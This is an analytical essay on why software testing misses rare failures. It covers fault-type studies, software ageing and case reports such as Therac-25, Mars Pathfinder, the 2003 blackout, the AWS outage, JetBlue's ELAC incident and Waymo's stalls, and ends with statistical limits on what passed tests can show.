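In *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (2010), Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi classified faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions (Timperley and colleagues incorrectly give 14). Of the 520 faults, 61.4% were Bohrbugs. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) reports that 36.5% were Mandelbugs. Chance can't explain why Bohrbugs were so much more common than in Gray's Tandem data. If Gray's 132 faults were independent,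 the 95% confidence interval for their share of Bohrbugs would reach only about 4%.

A third study came closer to NASA's result. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, classified the faults of a software product in use by their triggers, the conditions that brought each fault to light:

| Study | Software | How the researchers classified faults | Share that were not repeatable |
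|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Tandem's print spooler | Whether a retry failed | 99% |
| Grottke and colleagues | On-board software of 18 missions | Whether the conditions for failure were simple or complex | 36.5% |
| Chillarege | One product in use | The trigger of each fault | About 20–40% |

Prior use probably explains part of the gap. Tandem's software ran on more than 2,000 systems, so users would soon have noticed a bug that caused a failure every time they performed a common operation. A spacecraft's software may run on only one vehicle, which performs some manoeuvres only once. A repeatable bug in the code for entering orbit can stay hidden until the craft arrives, unless engineers tested that exact sequence on the ground.

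Maturity can't be the whole explanation, however. In Chillarege's product, the share of Mandelbugs seemed to fall as the product aged, whereas Gray's argument implies that it should rise. Old software also keeps changing, so an old module can contain new, repeatable bugs. Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, compared 7,128 bugs that reached users of open-source programs with an equal number that developers caught before release. The escaped bugs were concentrated in older code that developers had modified often.

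The researchers also classified faults differently from one another. The ArduPilot bug that kept a copter from arming again depends only on the order of commands, so Grottke and colleagues would presumably call it a Bohrbug. If restarting the software cleared the problem, it would be a Heisenbug by Gray's test, because the retry would succeed.

Whether a study counts failures or distinct bugs may matter even more. Gray took his faults from an error log, where one bug can appear many times. Suppose a program has six repeatable bugs and four intermittent ones. Users report each repeatable bug once and then avoid it or install a fix, but each intermittent bug causes 100 failures before anyone understands it. The log then contains 406 failures, 98.5% of them from intermittent bugs, even though 60% of the distinct bugs are repeatable. These two percentages are close to the two published results,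 although Gray does not say how many different bugs caused his 132 faults.

Finally, the records came from different sources. The spooler automatically logged faults, including those that the second process corrected before any user noticed. *The Nature of the Times to Flight Software Failure during Space Missions* (Alonso, Grottke and colleagues, 2012) took its NASA faults from problems that people reported during operations. Engineers may have been less likely to report a brief fault that disappeared by itself, or to find its cause, which would make intermittent faults look rarer than they were.

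Gray's data suggest that a failure in well-used software will probably not recur if the system retries. But repeatable bugs made up most of NASA's list, so testers still have reason to look for them.

### Software ageing

Some failures become more likely the longer a program runs without a restart. Engineers call this software ageing, although the code does not change. The usual cause is a small error that accumulates, such as memory that the program never releases or rounding error in repeated calculations. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* gives the fault in the Patriot missile system's software as a typical example. It also puts ageing-related bugs at 4.4% in the NASA study, which is about 23 bugs if the percentage is of all the faults, or about 8 if it is only of the Mandelbugs.

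A memory leak in the delivery robot shows why tests miss such bugs. The planner runs ten times a second and leaks one kilobyte each time, so it uses up the robot's four gigabytes of spare memory after about 111 hours. The developers test the robot for an hour every night and restart it before each test, so each test leaks only 36 megabytes, less than 1% of the spare memory. After 1,000 nights, the passed tests add up to nine times the hours the robot needs to fail, but the restarts have kept every test far from the failure.

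The same thing can happen when the time of failure is random. Let the probability that a program is still running after time *t* be

exp(−(*t*/*τ*)^*k*).

If *k* = 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* = 3, it rises with the square of the running time. For *τ* = 100 hours, the chance of at least one failure is:

| | One run of 100 hours | 100 runs of one hour, with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | 63% | 63% |
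| Ageing (*k* = 3) | 63% | 0.01% |

Adding up test hours from separate runs is valid only in the first row.

Some ageing failures are deterministic. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds returns to zero after 49.7 days, and software that compares times before and after that moment may fail in the same way every time. The failure still looks random to an engineer who doesn't record when each machine last started, because running time is then another of the unrecorded factors in *u*.

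Restarts hide ageing in service as well. If the robot's owner switches it off every evening, the leak may not cause a failure until a new owner leaves it running for a week. Gray's method would also have hidden some ageing. A process that takes over with fresh memory will usually succeed where the old one failed, so the failure counts as a Heisenbug, with no sign that running time caused it.

### Failures that people don't report

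Most field data depend on somebody noticing a failure and deciding to report it. Gray also analysed the causes of whole-system failures at Tandem, using reports from over 1,300 system-years of operation. He estimated from interviews with customers that Tandem learned of only half of all failures, so the average time between failures was 3.8 years, not the 7.8 years in the reports.

The unreported half of the outages had a different mix of causes from the reported half. Gray believed that customers reported about 75% of outages due to hardware but only about 30% of those due to their own application programs. If both had caused the same number of outages, hardware would have appeared to cause about two and a half times as many. He also suspected that operators were less willing to report failures they had caused themselves.

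Researchers' definitions can leave out more failures. In *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, Lee and Iyer (1995) studied only those software faults in Tandem's operating system that were serious enough to stop a processor and make a backup take over. Cotroneo and colleagues used phrases such as "steps to reproduce" in bug reports to help identify bugs that had reached users, and included only bugs that developers had fixed. A failure that a user saw once and could not repeat is unlikely to meet both conditions. Their method correctly classified 388 of the 400 cases they checked by hand, but that check covers only failures somebody had reported.

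A fleet of delivery robots would have the same gap in its records. If a delayed message makes a robot brake 15 centimetres too late and it hits a trolley, the operator will probably hear about it. On an empty pavement, the same fault causes no damage or complaint, so the operator counts it only if the robot records its braking distance at every stop and someone compares the figures.

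## Case reports of failures that testing had missed

Most failures that get a detailed report injured someone or stopped a service that many people relied on. A good report can show how the tests missed a particular condition, which fleet statistics can't. The six cases below date from 1985 to 2025. Engineers or investigators close to the events described all six, but the published accounts of two of the recent cases are still incomplete.

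### Therac-25: an edit made within eight seconds

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer. Only 11 were in use, according to lecture slides by Feitelson, but between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

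The machine could treat a patient with electrons directly or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which a turntable moved into the beam's path. Without the target in place, this beam would give the patient a huge overdose. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed the entry to "e" for electrons. By then the software had begun to set the magnets that steer the beam. This took about eight seconds, during which the software did not check properly for edits. The screen showed the corrected entry and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray strength.

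An operator who took more than eight seconds over the correction would not have triggered the fault. The Tyler operator was fast because she had entered the same kind of data hundreds of times, and the machine had treated more than 500 patients there before the accident. AECL's engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the fault and failed. The hospital put the machine back into use, and four days later the same operator made the same quick correction and another patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist then worked with her until they could produce the error message at will, and found that it appeared only when she typed the correction quickly.

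AECL had done little testing of the software in isolation, according to Leveson and Turner. Its quality manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the first safety analysis did not cover the software, and when problems began, investigators looked only at the hardware. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, had only partial information about how AECL developed and checked the software.

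The last overdose, at Yakima in Washington State, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only if a one-byte variable was not zero. A set-up routine added one to the variable on every pass, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes while the turntable was out of place, the machine skipped the check. If each press came at a random moment, the chance of this was 1 in 256, so a tester would need about 770 presses with the turntable out of place for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

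AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents by telling hospitals to disable the cursor key. It later corrected both software errors and added independent hardware protection.

### Mars Pathfinder: a reset that engineers had already seen

NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft landed on Mars on 4 July 1997. *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997) reports that a few days after the landing, soon after the spacecraft began collecting weather data, its computer started resetting itself and losing data each time.

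The cause was a priority inversion, in which an urgent thread ends up waiting for a less urgent one. A high-priority thread moved data over the spacecraft's main bus, a low-priority thread collected the weather data, and several medium-priority threads did other work. The weather thread sometimes held a lock that the bus thread needed. This was normally harmless, because the weather thread soon released it. But if a medium-priority thread became ready to run while the weather thread held the lock, it interrupted the weather thread, which then couldn't release the lock. The bus thread had to wait for both.

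The bus worked in cycles of 125 milliseconds. If the bus thread had not finished by the start of the next cycle, the software treated this as a serious fault and reset the computer. Suppose the weather thread needs the lock for another 2 milliseconds when a medium-priority thread interrupts it. If the interruption lasts 20 milliseconds, the bus thread waits 22 milliseconds and still finishes in time, but if it lasts 150 milliseconds, the computer resets. The failure occurred only when an interruption at the wrong moment coincided with a heavy workload.

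Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, discussed the fault two years later in *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999). In his written account, included in *What really happened on Mars?* (Microsoft Research, 1997), he acknowledges that the team had seen the resets before the landing. They could not reproduce the problem and gave it a lower priority than the entry and landing software, which had to work the first time. They had also tested with the highest data rates and the most scientific activity they expected, but the link from Mars was better than expected, so the spacecraft did more work than in any test.

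After the resets began on Mars, the team repeatedly ran the same activities on a copy of the spacecraft's computer. They reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours, and a recording of the threads' activity made the cause obvious. They fixed it by changing one setting of the lock to turn on priority inheritance. With this setting, a thread that holds the lock temporarily takes on the priority of the highest-priority thread waiting for it, so medium-priority work can no longer interrupt it.

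Sha, Rajkumar and a colleague had described both the problem and the remedy years earlier, in a paper that Schneider (1998) identifies in *Re*, a reply to Jones. The operating system offered the remedy as an option, but the team had left it off for this lock.

The repair was delayed partly because of how people treat intermittent failures. The team's decision was defensible, because a landing failure would have ended the mission, while a reset only interrupted it. But the pre-launch reset, like a flaky test, was evidence of a possible bug, and in this case the bug was real.

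### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that stopped silently

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and left about 50 million people without electricity. About two hours before the wider grid collapsed, a software fault stopped the alarms at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where investigators believe the blackout began. The fault did not start the blackout.

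A coding error in FirstEnergy's control system, GE Energy's XA/21, allowed two processes to write to a shared data structure at the same time. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The operators saw no new alarms, just as they would if the grid were healthy, and got no warning that the alarms had stopped. According to the investigators' report, quoted in CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*, they "remained unaware that their electrical system condition was beginning to degrade".

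GE and a contractor searched about a million lines of code for the cause. They reproduced the crash in a laboratory only after slowing the system with delays added to the code while feeding it alarms (The Register, 2004). This took about eight weeks from the blackout. The delays worked because they kept the data structure open for longer. If two processes collide only when both write within the same 2 milliseconds, extending that window to 2 seconds makes a collision about a thousand times as likely.

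According to Neowin's *Software Bug Contributed to Blackout*, FirstEnergy's spokesman said the fault had never appeared before that day. So years of ordinary use, which had exercised the alarm program far more than any test could, had not revealed it either. A collision is more likely when events occur at a high rate, so the alarm system was most likely to fail when operators needed it most, as on August 14, when an unusual number of alarms came close together.

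FirstEnergy installed GE's corrections and moved up its plans to buy a different system. The order quoted in ADTmag's *Don't shoot the developer* (2004) required the company to replace XA/21 and, until then, to install every correction known to be necessary for reliable operation.

### Amazon Web Services: a check that had gone out of date

The best documented recent case also involved a race condition. Late on 19 October 2025, the DynamoDB database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, became unreachable in northern Virginia, one of its main regions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the failure happened.

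Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the network addresses of machines that can answer. AWS updates these addresses automatically. A component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines to use. AWS runs three copies of another component, the Enactor, in separate locations so that the others can carry on if one fails. Each copy picks up plans and applies them to each of the service's names in turn.

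Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It normally finishes soon afterwards, so the check is still valid. On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow, because it had to retry its updates to several names. The steps then fell in this order:

| Step | Slow Enactor | Second Enactor | Addresses listed for DynamoDB |
|---|---|---|---|
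| 1 | Checks that its plan is new and starts | | Valid |
| 2 | Retries its updates to other names | Applies a much newer plan to every name | Valid and up to date |
| 3 | Reaches DynamoDB's main name and applies its old plan | Starts to delete very old plans | Out of date |
| 4 | | Deletes the plan that the slow Enactor has just applied | None |

The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the addresses after about two and a half hours.

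The length of the delay matters because the clean-up removes only plans that are many generations old. Suppose the Planner wrote one plan a minute and the clean-up removed plans more than ten generations old. A five-minute delay would let an old plan replace a newer one until the next update corrected it. Only a delay of more than ten minutes could empty the record. A tester who added delays of a few seconds, or even a few minutes, would have seen the system recover every time.

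AWS does not describe how it had tested this automation. Its engineers had clearly expected delays, since the Enactors retry when another copy blocks them. Each update to a name was also a transaction, which prevents two copies from leaving the name half changed. But the transaction did not recheck the plan's age at the moment of writing. If it had, it would have rejected the old plan regardless of the delay.

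The disruption continued after DynamoDB recovered, lasting until 2:20 the next afternoon. Another AWS system manages the physical servers on which customers start virtual machines, and it must renew a lease with each server every few minutes. It depends on DynamoDB, so the leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that leases timed out before the work was complete. Each time-out added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines, and restoring the leases took about three hours.

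This second failure didn't depend on precise timing and would probably have occurred after any outage long enough for most of the leases to expire. AWS is now adding tests of recovery from such an outage to its existing large-scale tests. A smaller failure in the customer support service shows a similar gap. AWS had designed the service to keep working if a system that holds account information didn't respond. During the outage, that system responded with invalid data instead, and the support service locked out legitimate users.

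AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide and said it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before switching it back on.

### JetBlue flight 1230: a software update and a possible bit flip

Eleven days later, on 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air over the Gulf of Mexico when its nose suddenly pitched down. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement within four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

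The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help to control its pitch and roll. According to the fault report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause and replaced it. The aircraft then passed its checks. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation authority, adds that the pitch-down probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other.

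On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the problem affected only one version of the computer, ELAC B, running software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move in a way that overloaded the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to go back to the previous software version, L103+, before the next flight, which took about three hours per aircraft. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to an update from Airbus (2025). In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change.

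#### Whether radiation was the cause

A high-energy particle that strikes a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset, or a bit flip. The chip is undamaged and works normally afterwards, so the event may leave no trace.

Airbus reached this explanation by elimination. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a rig that combined a simulator with real aircraft parts, and ruled out all of them except a bit flip. This argument is only as strong as the engineers' list of possible causes. For example, a race during the switch between computers might not have appeared on the rig, for the same reasons that reruns on one machine often miss races.

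Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, radiation specialists at the University of Surrey, found Airbus's wording puzzling. They pointed out in the university's *Expert comment* (2025) that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal on 30 October. A solar storm raised it to nearly ten times the normal level, but not until 11 November. SIDC therefore considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible cause.

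Normal radiation could well have been enough to flip a bit. SIDC cites an estimate that aircraft memory could have had around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of the November storm. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate is about 6. A computer with one megabyte of unprotected memory would then have a bit flip about every 170 hours, and 1,000 aircraft in flight with such computers would together have about six per hour. A quiet sun is therefore weak evidence against a bit flip, but it does mean that grounding these aircraft during solar storms would not have been enough.

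The investigators have been more cautious than Airbus, and radiation remains the company's explanation rather than an official finding. The NTSB text, whose preliminary version came out on 29 January 2026, mentions a concern with the design of the ELAC's software as a possible contributing factor but does not mention radiation. The FAA's directive refers only to a malfunction. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the NTSB was still investigating and Airbus had released no more details.

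#### A known hazard

Whatever struck the computer, Airbus considered the same hardware safe with the older software, L103+. Particles hit the hardware equally often whichever version it runs, so if Airbus is right, L104 must have lacked some protection that L103+ had, or added something that needed protection.

Daniels, an engineer who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, describes redundancy as the main defence against bit flips. Three computers do the same calculation, and if a bit flip changes one result, the other two outvote it. Software can add a second layer of protection. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. A value stored as 0101, 0101 and 1010 might become 0111, 0101 and 1010 after a bit flip. The software inverts the third copy, which then matches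 the second, and restores the first.

European and American regulators had published guidance on such measures years before. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that kept no spare copies of its data and that the other computers did not cross-check.

Nobody has published how the developers tested L104 against bit flips. Ordinary tests on the ground would be unlikely to include a bit flip at the wrong moment, because the atmosphere absorbs most of the particles. Testers can instead change bits in memory deliberately while the software runs. Most changes have no effect, so such a test has to try many bits at many moments, and even a careful programme could have missed the critical combination.

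### Waymo: the same rare condition everywhere at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions or in traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

In an account published a few days later, Waymo said that its software treats a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the software sometimes sent a request for a remote employee to confirm what it had detected before the car proceeded. With so many lights out, the requests arrived faster than people could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

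Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a request then will wait another ten minutes for an answer. A team sized for the yearly average would be overwhelmed, because the surge would hardly change that average.

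A test of one car at one dark junction would pass, and so would a thousand such tests run one after another, because help was available unless many cars needed it at once. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The procedure had become less suitable as the fleet grew, even though each car behaved the same way at a dark junction. Waymo planned to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could proceed more decisively, and to improve its emergency procedures.

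The delivery robots would face the same problem if they all asked for help when it snowed. Their developers would need to test the help desk along with the robots.

### Which conditions a tester could have tried

It is tempting to divide these cases into conditions that engineers knew about and conditions that nobody had listed. Most of them fall somewhere in between:

| Case | What varied | What engineers already knew |
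|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler | Speed of a correction | Operators made corrections |
| Mars Pathfinder | Workload and thread timing | Unexplained resets had occurred in tests |
| 2003 blackout | Moment at which two processes wrote data | Apparently nothing about this fault |
| AWS | Length of a delay | Enactors could block and delay each other |
| JetBlue | Probably one bit in memory | Bit flips were a recognised hazard |
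| Waymo | Number of cars needing help at once | Traffic lights could lose power |

In five of the six cases, engineers knew of the main condition behind the failure but had apparently not tested the particular speed, combination or scale that caused it. A longer list of conditions would not have been enough by itself, because twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, without counting differences in how long each condition lasts or the order in which they begin.

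The cases also differ in how hard the missing test would have been. The Therac-25 test needed only a fast typist. Waymo could have simulated the requests from a whole fleet, and Pathfinder's engineers could have tested with a heavier workload than they expected. Testing for bit flips requires special tools, but the hazard was well known and regulators had written guidance on it. The AWS race was harder to anticipate, although a test that paused one Enactor for long enough would have exposed it. The XA/21 fault was probably the hardest to find. GE's engineers needed weeks to reproduce it, even though they knew that the alarm program had failed and roughly when.

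Each of these tests looks obvious once the condition that caused the failure is known. Before the failure, a developer would have had to choose it from many other plausible tests, most of which would have found nothing.

The failures at Tyler, on Mars, in Ohio and in the first stage of the AWS outage all depended on timing. Replaying the program's inputs without their original timing would not have reproduced any of them reliably. A record of when each key was pressed would have made the Tyler failure repeatable, as the physicist and the operator demonstrated. The other three also depended on the timing of events inside the computers, such as when one process interrupted another.

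Waymo's backlog and the expired leases at AWS differed in that any realistic simulation with enough cars or servers would probably have produced them on the first attempt. An earlier Airbus accident is an even clearer example of an unusual but repeatable input. In 2008, an A330 flown by Qantas pitched down violently, injuring more than 100 people. One of its sensor units had sent false spikes in its measurements of the angle between the wing and the airflow, and two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart misled the flight control software. The Australian investigators considered a bit flip extremely unlikely as the cause of the spikes, according to SIDC. Repairing the software did not require knowing the cause, because the same pattern of spikes would mislead it whatever had produced them.

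If the JetBlue event was a bit flip, it belongs to neither group. The bit would have flipped by chance in the hardware, but a tester who flipped the same bit at the same moment might get the same result every time.

### What the reports leave out

These cases can't show how often testing misses a dangerous condition, because nobody writes a report about a condition that testing caught. There is also no reliable count of the times nothing went wrong, such as when Therac-25 operators made quick corrections without harm or bit flips caused no failure in A320 computers. Daniels suspects that bit flips are common at cruising altitude and that most aircraft software tolerates them, and would like to know the real number.

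The design of the surrounding system also affects which faults become known. The older Therac-20 contained the same editing error that killed patients on the Therac-25. Its hardware interlocks blocked the beam and at worst blew a fuse, so nobody recognised the error in that machine until after the Tyler accidents.

Race conditions may be over-represented here too, because they make memorable stories and this selection favours non-determinism. Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors played a part. They wrote that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled environmental conditions. Waymo's backlog is more like those accidents than like a race condition.

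Several of the most detailed accounts come from the companies responsible. AWS, Waymo, Airbus and GE had records that outsiders lacked, but they also had an interest in describing their failures as rare and hard to foresee. Reeves was unusually frank in admitting that his team had seen the resets before the landing. Without that admission, Pathfinder would look like a case in which testing had given no warning.

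## What passed tests can support in a safety argument

Developers have to write a safety case before any accident happens, so the test record behind it often contains no failures. A clean record still puts an upper limit on the system's plausible failure rate, but only if the tests were independent of each other and resembled the conditions of use.

### The bound from a clean record

As with the reruns described earlier, *n* independent runs that each fail with probability *p* all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Here the developers know *n* and want to limit *p*. The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when

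(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 passed trips, the delivery robot's developers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1 trip in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes ten times as many passed trips, while raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more. A single failure in *n* trips raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*.

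The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of test series this long would have no failures. This doesn't make it 95% probable that the rate is below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on what the developers had reason to believe before testing.

The bound covers only failures that the test oracle detects. If the oracle detects a share *d* of all failures, a clean record supports only a bound of 3/(*dn*), so an oracle that misses half the failures doubles the bound. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* points out that when a test has no single correct answer, an algorithm must decide which responses are acceptable, and that this algorithm is safety-critical.

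### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft computers at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They accept that software doesn't wear out and that a program is either correct or incorrect. But an incorrect program still fails at random, because the environment determines which inputs it receives and when.

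In one example, a flight computer processes ten inputs a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It handles 360,000 inputs per flight, so it can fail on at most about 3 inputs in 10^15. Its mean time to failure must be at least about 10^10 hours. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the 3/*n* rule, claiming that failure rate with 95% confidence would require testing for three times as long without a failure.

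The same requirement is much easier to check for a system that rarely has to act. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected testing time of 16 days. They point out that real-time control systems are almost never like this.

Finding and repairing bugs doesn't remove the difficulty. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that developers would have to repair 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

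Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a program will keep working. For an observer with no prior opinion about its reliability, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* hours with probability

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer would give the system an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and a 95% chance of running another 53. To give it an even chance of surviving 10^9 hours, the observer would first need to see 10^9 hours without failure. Such requirements have a practical basis, because even a rate of 10^-9 failures per hour means about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

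The best-known calculation for road vehicles is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10^-8 gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

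Those 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if nobody dies. If the cars had the human death rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less severe outcomes are easier to measure because they are more common. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate.

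### When the tests leave out a condition

In a discussion of the RAND report, Peter Bishop estimated that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the autonomous cars would have to drive under the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. If the conditions differ, the bound on the crash rate can be badly wrong.

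Let *w*(*c*) be the share of trips in use on which condition *c* occurs, and *p*(*c*) the probability that the system fails on such a trip. If the list of conditions covers every trip exactly once, the failure rate in the field is

*q* = Σ *w*(*c*) *p*(*c*).

Suppose a certain kind of wet leaf cover occurs on 1 trip in 1,000 and makes the robot fail on 1 in 100 of those trips, and the robot never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5. The developers run three million simulated trips on clean paving, and all of them pass. The 3/*n* rule gives a bound of 10^-6, ten times too low. With three hundred million passes, the bound would be 10^-8, a thousand times too low.

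If the developers had drawn the three million trips from the operational profile, about 3,000 would have included the leaves and about 30 would have failed. They could also have tested the leaves separately. 300 such trips would have a 95% chance of revealing the fault, and 300 passes would support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in leaves. Since leaves occur on 0.001 of trips, they would add at most 10^-5 to the overall failure rate. Directed testing can replace hundreds of thousands of ordinary trips if the developers know that the condition exists and how common it is. If leaves actually cover the pavement on 1 trip in 100, the true rate is 10^-4, ten times the calculated bound.

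Tests under the listed conditions can't rule out failures under conditions missing from the list. Suppose the developers' list covers 99.9% of trips and they know nothing about the rest. In the worst case, the robot fails on every trip the list doesn't cover, so no number of tests under the listed conditions can support a bound on the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. To claim a bound of 10^-6 this way, they would have to show that the list covers all but one trip in a million, which is another measurement problem.

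Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software generally. Reliability is specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

### Runs that count only once

Three million passes can also provide far fewer than three million observations. A deterministic test that has passed will always pass again if nothing changes, so rerunning it adds no evidence about other trips.

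If a team runs 50 scenarios 10,000 times each in a fully deterministic simulator and every run passes, it has only 50 observations, because repeating a scenario always gives the same result. By the 3/*n* rule, those observations support an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, and only if the team drew the scenarios at random from the operational profile. Counting all 500,000 runs as separate observations would wrongly put the bound at 6 in a million. If engineers chose the scenarios by hand, the passes show that the software handles those 50 cases in the simulator, but they support no statistical bound on the failure rate in use.

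Batches of runs that share one condition have a similar effect. If the developers run 1,000 tests on each of 300 nights, and a failure depends entirely on that night's server load, passing every test shows only that the failure occurs on at most about 1% of nights.

The unit used to count the evidence also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use the example of a safety monitor that allows or blocks each move a car plans. Their illustrative log has 50,000 decisions, four of them wrong. At ten decisions a second, that would be only 83 minutes of driving. They acknowledge that successive decisions can affect each other, so treating them as independent is an approximation at best. A monitor that misses a cyclist in one decision will probably miss her in the next.

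### Tests that nobody can repeat exactly

Fixing the random seed may make a unit test of a randomised path planner repeatable, but a whole vehicle is generally so sensitive to starting conditions that repeating a test exactly can be essentially impossible (Koopman and Wagner, 2016, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*). Koopman and Wagner report that engineers put significant effort into forcing or tricking a robot into a particular behaviour.

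A single pass is then very weak evidence about a scenario. Putting *n* = 1 into the original equation gives *p* = 0.95, so one pass supports only the claim that the vehicle fails that scenario less than 95% of the time. A bound of 1% takes 300 passes. If a scenario failed in 1 run out of 20 before a repair, the developers need 59 clean runs afterwards, because with fewer runs, a useless repair would have more than a 5% chance of passing them all.

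Koopman and Wagner also warn about "black swan" failures in machine-learning systems, which generalise from examples. Thousands of miles without a surprise don't show that the next mile will be free of one. This problem is more serious if surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which kinds of event that are each extremely rare together make up a substantial share of the total.

Suppose every surprise makes the robot fail, and its developers repair each kind perfectly as soon as they have seen it once. The table compares two possible worlds after a million test trips:

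| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 10,000 trips | 1 in 100 million trips |
| Failure rate at the start | 1 in 1,000 trips | 1 in 1,000 trips |
| Kinds found and repaired | 10 | About 995 |
| Failure rate afterwards | Practically zero | About 1 in 1,010 trips |

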